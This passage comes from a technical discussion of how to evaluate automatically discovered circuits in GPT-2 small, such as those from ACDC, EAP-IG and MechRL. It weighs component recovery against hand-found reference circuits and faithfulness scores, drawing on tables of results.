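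Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the IOI circuit often failed when the object was romantic, and they suggest that other parts of the model become active in such contexts. Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace. But four of those six share the same clean prompt, and the remaining four pairs involve a basketball, so the list alone is weak evidence. They also report further support for the pattern.

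Sampling can bound how common large failures are, but it can't establish the worst case. With 1,282 independent pairs, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile.

Another test uses the proposed mechanism to predict how the intact model will behave, so it needs no ablation. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John a third time instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. The test supports the idea that the model detects repeated names, but it can't distinguish between circuits that do this. Wang and colleagues concede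 that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on prompts of this kind. According to the published account, the circuit has no name to output when both names occur twice, so it should fail. The table gives the average logit difference over 200 prompts of each kind.

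| Prompts | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Right name twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Right name three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit still worked, and it outperformed the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The published circuit keeps the heads that detect repeats only at the second "John", where they are needed in the original prompts. Mean ablation therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is also a repeat, which should have made the task harder, so the circuit suppresses only "John" and gets the right answer.

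The heads may still be the right ones. Nainani and colleagues derived new circuits for the two kinds of prompt, and these contained all the heads of the original circuit, with an edge overlap of 92% and 85%. Anyone who had checked only whether the circuit gave the right answer would have counted the result as a success, but comparing individual heads in the circuit and in the intact model revealed the problem. One S-inhibition head divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the intact model, but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John".

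## What does recovering components found by hand show?

Researchers can also compare a discovered circuit with a reference circuit that other researchers worked out earlier by hand. The usual measure is component recovery, the share of the reference circuit's components that the discovered circuit contains. Khadka uses it to test whether MechRL's circuits are artefacts of the reward. The people who found the reference circuits did not use that reward, so a circuit that only exploits it would not be especially likely to contain the same components. If the circuit does contain them, that is evidence from outside the search that it is not just an artefact of the reward.

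Recovering components found by hand is evidence that a circuit is not an artefact, but the strength of that evidence varies a lot. A circuit that includes most of the network will include most of any reference circuit, whether or not it is an artefact. And if the reference circuit came from a similar method, the two may agree because both methods make the same mistakes.

### ACDC and five reference circuits

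Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC against the hand-found circuits for IOI, greater-than and docstring completion, and against the two compiled programs. They again used the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of reference edges that a method keeps against the share of all other edges it keeps.

With resampling, ACDC did well on the three circuits found by hand when it optimised the KL divergence, but not always when it optimised the task's own measure. That measure is the logit difference for IOI and docstring, and the corresponding difference in probabilities for greater-than. The table compares ACDC with HISP.

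| Task | ACDC, KL divergence | ACDC, task's own measure | HISP, KL divergence | HISP, task's own measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.805 | 0.821 |

With the logit difference, HISP recovered the IOI circuit much better than ACDC did. But HISP was also one of the methods that could fit the reset network, which did not perform induction. A method can therefore do fairly well on recovery and still be prone to artefacts.

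An ROC curve can also make a circuit look good when most of its edges are surplus, because the reference circuit is a small part of the graph. The IOI reference has 1,041 edges, which leaves about 31,450 others. A circuit with 90% of the reference edges and only 5% of the others would contain about 940 correct edges and 1,570 surplus ones.

Two of ACDC's individual circuits are more impressive than the curves. For greater-than, one run kept 68 edges, which are all in the 262-edge reference circuit and cover all five of its component types. For IOI, the nine heads that ACDC returned at one threshold were all in the published circuit. Nine heads picked at random would all be in that circuit about once in 18 million attempts. Both of ACDC's circuits leave out most of their reference circuits, but chance can't explain why everything they contain is in them.

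However, the greater-than circuit came from a run that optimised the difference in probabilities, and ACDC's AUC in that setting was only 0.461. ACDC found a very clean circuit at one threshold but did poorly over the whole range of thresholds. Without a reference circuit, a researcher would not have known which threshold to trust.

### How good are the reference circuits?

Conmy and colleagues warn that the reference circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones. They also had to fill in some details. For IOI, they added the MLP layers and connected every head in one class to every head in the next wherever the published diagram links the two classes. For greater-than, the published account includes so many early connections into the middle heads that these would have made up more than half of the reference, so they compromised by keeping only those from early MLP layers.

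The docstring task shows that a disagreement can come from errors in the reference circuit. ACDC found five of the eight heads in the published circuit and one head that was not in it. The circuit's discoverers later added that head themselves because it improved performance. Of the three heads ACDC missed, two turned out to be irrelevant on these prompts, and the discoverers had described the third as helpful but not essential. Counting heads alone would have made ACDC look much worse than it was.

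Recovering a reference circuit also shows less when the reference itself performs poorly. In Geng and colleagues' test, the docstring reference matched the model's answer on only 34% of new prompts. In Conmy and colleagues' test, it had an average logit difference of −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it preferred a wrong argument name. The ACDC circuit closest to the reference, which had 34 edges to the reference's 37, did about as badly, at −1.7. An ACDC circuit with 258 edges reached 0.58. A search for a higher score therefore has to move away from the reference here, and it's unclear whether that brings it closer to the real mechanism.

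### MechRL's recovery counts

Khadka reports component recovery for six behaviours that the MechRL policy had not trained on. In the gendered pronoun task, for example, the model should continue "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The trained policy produced the circuits without further training. The necessity column gives $f$ after ablating the circuit in the full model, and the specificity column gives $f$ for a random circuit of the same size, so values near zero are good in both. The last column gives the size of the smallest circuit with $f$ of at least 0.9 that Khadka found with ACDC.

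| Behaviour | Edges | Necessity | Specificity | Components recovered | Edges with ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 628 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7 of 7 | 67 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 480 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11 of 12 | 163 |
| Acronyms | 491 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7 of 8 | 103 |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 5 of 5 | 108 |
| Opposite syllogism | 779 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 9 of 9 | 155 |
| Multiple choice | 819 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 3 of 3 | 217 |
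| Country–capital | 753 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No reference | None (best $f$ 0.72) |

Together, the circuits contain 42 of the 44 components that earlier researchers had named. Khadka concludes that the circuits capture the behaviours' actual mechanisms, but gives no counts for IOI, greater-than or docstring completion. These behaviours have the best-studied references, but the policy was also trained on them.

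These behaviours were new to the policy, but the reported scores probably come from the same prompts that guided the cuts. Khadka generated twenty pairs of prompts for each behaviour and mentions no separate test set. Conmy and colleagues, by contrast, scored their induction circuits on held-out text. Necessity and specificity are measured by ablation, as the score is, so recovery is the only one of the three checks that could be independent of the search.

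### How surprising is full recovery?

Component recovery measures recall (how much of the reference the circuit contains) but not precision (how much of the circuit belongs to the reference), so the full model has perfect recovery on every task. MechRL's circuits are much smaller than the full model, but they have 3 to 11 times as many edges as ACDC needed for the same behaviours, so a large part of them may be surplus.

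To judge how surprising 7 of 7 is, one needs to know how many components the circuit contains, which Khadka does not report. Suppose that all seven are attention heads and that the circuit contains 100 of the model's 144 heads. A random choice of 100 heads would include all seven with probability

$$\binom{137}{93}\Big/\binom{144}{100} \approx 0.07 .$$

With 50 heads, the probability would be about 0.0005. Hanna and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to test whether two circuits overlap more than they would by chance. For the multiple-choice task, a random set of 100 heads would include all three named components about a third of the time.

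The six behaviours together are stronger evidence than any one of them. A random choice of heads would recover at least 42 of the 44 components less than once in ten thousand attempts if each circuit contained 100 heads, but most of the time if each contained 140. The strength of the result therefore depends almost entirely on the number of heads in each circuit, which is missing.

It could easily be high, because a component might count as recovered if the circuit includes any of its edges. Every head in GPT-2 small has at least 412 edges. The chance that 628 random edges include none of a given head's is therefore at most

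$$\left(1-\frac{412}{32{,}491}\right)^{628} \approx 0.0003 ,$$

so a random circuit as large as the one for gendered pronouns would include all seven named heads more than 99% of the time. MechRL's edges are probably concentrated on fewer components than random edges would be, and Khadka may have used a stricter rule. An easy check would be to count the named components in the random circuits from the specificity test. If those circuits also contain all seven, then full recovery is compatible with an $f$ of zero.

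Chance is also too weak a baseline, because an artefact produced by a search is not a random set of components. Both the artefact and the reference will tend to contain components that strongly influence the output, so they are likely to overlap more than chance would predict. For example, an IOI circuit in which backup heads replace the three name movers describes the wrong mechanism, but it could still contain the other 23 of the 26 published heads, or 88%. MechRL recovers the same percentage for acronyms, with 7 of 8 components. It matters which component is missing, and Khadka doesn't say which one it is.

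### What EAP-IG had already found

Since MechRL can only remove edges from EAP-IG's 3,000 candidates, it can't add a component that EAP-IG left out. The candidate sets must therefore have contained at least 42 of the 44 named components before pruning. The policy's contribution was to keep them while removing 61% to 84% of the candidate edges.

Khadka considers the objection that the policy merely inherits a good set of edges. He replies partly that, on nine of ten behaviours, MechRL's circuits reproduce the output at least as well as the same number of edges ranked highest by EAP-IG. Khadka also looked at the edges in each circuit that choosing by rank would have left out. In a circuit of 628 edges, for example, these are the ones ranked below 628th. They made up 30–50% of each circuit, compared with the 63–85% expected if the policy had picked from the candidates at random. Deleting them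 lowered $f$ on nine of ten behaviours.

This is decent evidence that the policy does more than copy the ranking. But both parts of the reply concern $f$, which the policy optimises, and an artefact would also contain edges that raise $f$. Neither part shows whether the policy helps recover the named components. An edge that EAP-IG ranked 700th may connect two components that already have higher-ranked edges in the circuit, in which case keeping it recovers nothing new. To find out whether the policy helped, one would have to count the named components in the top-ranked circuit of the same size.

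If that circuit contained just as many, MechRL's recovery of them would be due mainly to EAP-IG's ranking. It would provide little evidence about the later stage, where the policy optimises the reward and reward hacking could occur. This would not mean that MechRL's circuits were wrong.

### How independent are the references?

Mathwin and colleagues used an automated search, ACDC, to find the reference circuit for gendered pronouns. Conmy and colleagues, who developed ACDC, report this and present it as an example of new research that their algorithm made possible. MechRL's 7 of 7 therefore shows that two automated searches agree. Both ablate edges and check how much the output changes, so they could make the same mistake.

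Conmy and colleagues describe the main route through this circuit as five heads and two MLP layers. Khadka also counts seven components but does not list them. If these are the same seven, one is the first MLP layer, which seems to matter for almost every behaviour in GPT-2 small and would be in nearly any good circuit.

The agreement still has some value, because Mathwin and colleagues checked ACDC's output against the intact model and confirmed that the heads attend where the proposed mechanism requires. For example, two middle heads attend to the name, and two late heads attend to the word "is", where the model seems to have gathered the information about gender. They ran further patching experiments on the route through that word.

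Khadka cites the other five references without describing how they were found. Calling them the result of human analysis does not rule out an automated search, since human analysis can begin with one. Each would have to be checked separately.

Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC to automate the patching experiments that researchers had been doing by hand, so even a circuit found entirely by hand is not a fully independent check on ACDC's results. For example, a person and an algorithm that both use resampling or mean ablation would both miss a component that sends the same signal on every prompt, and a comparison of their circuits would count the shared omission as agreement.

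A reference circuit can also influence the design of a search. *S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned mask that keeps or removes each component and assigns it one of two roles. The role, either passing information along or transforming it, depends on how much the component changes the similarities between tokens. Zheng and colleagues motivate these roles by comparing the published circuits for IOI and acronyms, then test the method on the same two tasks. They report that it recovers known circuits, but those circuits helped shape the method, so this is weaker evidence than recovering a circuit that played no part in its design.

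Their main results come from a form of necessity test. In GPT-2, removing the components that S³martCirc selected reduced accuracy on acronyms by 97.5%, compared with 54.7% for the best competing method. On IOI, removing the roughly 38 components chosen by a method based on integrated gradients reduced accuracy by only 0.2%.

### Right components, wrong circuit

Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can recover most of the components found by hand and still be unfaithful. The smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the published IOI circuit had a faithfulness score of 0%, the same as an empty circuit. The corresponding circuit for greater-than scored 51%.

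This can happen because a circuit consists of edges as well as components. On subject–verb agreement, EAP tended to leave out the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, and the circuit performed very poorly without it. With around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the circuit from direct ablation than EAP-IG's did, but it was much less faithful. EAP also selected many heads without any incoming edges. Such a head receives only corrupted signals, so it contributes nothing, but it would still count as recovered if the criterion required only an outgoing edge.

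Overlap is of some use as a guide. Hanna and colleagues ran circuits for eight tasks on one another's prompts and found a correlation of 0.87 between the share of components two circuits had in common and how well one worked on the other's task. But this correlation came largely from pairs with very high or very low overlap, and moderate overlap was not informative. For example, their circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" leads to "gems") had a Jaccard index of 0.58 with the one for naming a capital's country. The category circuit achieved 61% of the country circuit's faithfulness on the country task, but the country circuit achieved only 20% of the category circuit's faithfulness on the category task.

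MechRL's circuits have high recovery and fairly high scores, so they don't show this failure. The right components could still be connected in the wrong way. Recovering a reference circuit's edges would be a stricter test, but it's possible only if the reference specifies them.

A method can also score highly without recovering the published heads. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on IOI in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (CircuitKIT). They checked each method's fifteen highest-ranked components in GPT-2 small against fifteen heads from the published circuit. The CDT method had a perfect score but found none of the published heads. EAP-GP is a variant of EAP that averages gradients along a different path, and IBCircuit is a learned mask.

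| Method | Score with corrupted signals | Score with zero ablation | Published heads recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 of 15 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 of 15 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 of 15 |
| CDT | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 of 15 |

Each method could select only fifteen components, so these figures measure precision as well as recall. Fifteen components chosen at random would include between one and two of the published heads on average, so the EAP methods did far better than chance, but ACDC did not.

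CDT did badly in this comparison, but the comparison was biased against it. Twelve of its fifteen components were MLP layers, which the published circuit doesn't cover. CDT could therefore have matched at most three heads, and three heads chosen at random would miss all fifteen heads in the published circuit about 72% of the time. The model can't do the task without its MLP layers, so CDT may have found something real that the published circuit was never meant to describe. We can't tell from the recovery count whether it did or whether its circuit is an artefact.

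How much ACDC recovers depends heavily on the settings. In Conmy and colleagues' run, it returned nine heads, all in the published circuit. In this comparison, with the same model and task, it found two of fifteen. Seth and colleagues attribute its poor performance to forcing ACDC's edges into a fixed number of components. Poor recovery in one set-up is therefore weak evidence against the method.

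### Behaviours that nobody has studied

Researchers most want automated search for behaviours that nobody has analysed by hand, but these have no known components to recover. For example, MechRL's country–capital circuit passed the necessity and specificity tests, but its $f$ was only 0.843 and there was no published circuit to compare it with. Hanna and colleagues found circuits for a related task, naming the country for a given capital. But they used automated methods including EAP-IG, which also chose MechRL's candidate edges, so agreement between the circuits would not be independent evidence.

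If a method finds the known components on many behaviours, that is some reason to trust it on new ones, assuming the new behaviours resemble the old ones. They may not, because people tend to analyse simple behaviours that depend on a few components. Khadka also left out induction, although it has a well-studied circuit, because a faithful circuit could be found only with about 16,000 candidate edges. MechRL's recovery results therefore cover only behaviours that fit into 3,000 edges.

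Recovery is also hard to check in larger models. Khadka chose GPT-2 small because it is the model with published component-level circuits. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on five larger models, with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, and reported scores, stability and comparisons with random circuits, but not recovery. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, the circuit scored 1.000 with corrupted signals and 0.244 with zero ablation. Researchers could compare such a circuit with the published heads in GPT-2 small, but for Gemma they would first have to do by hand the analysis that the search was supposed to replace.
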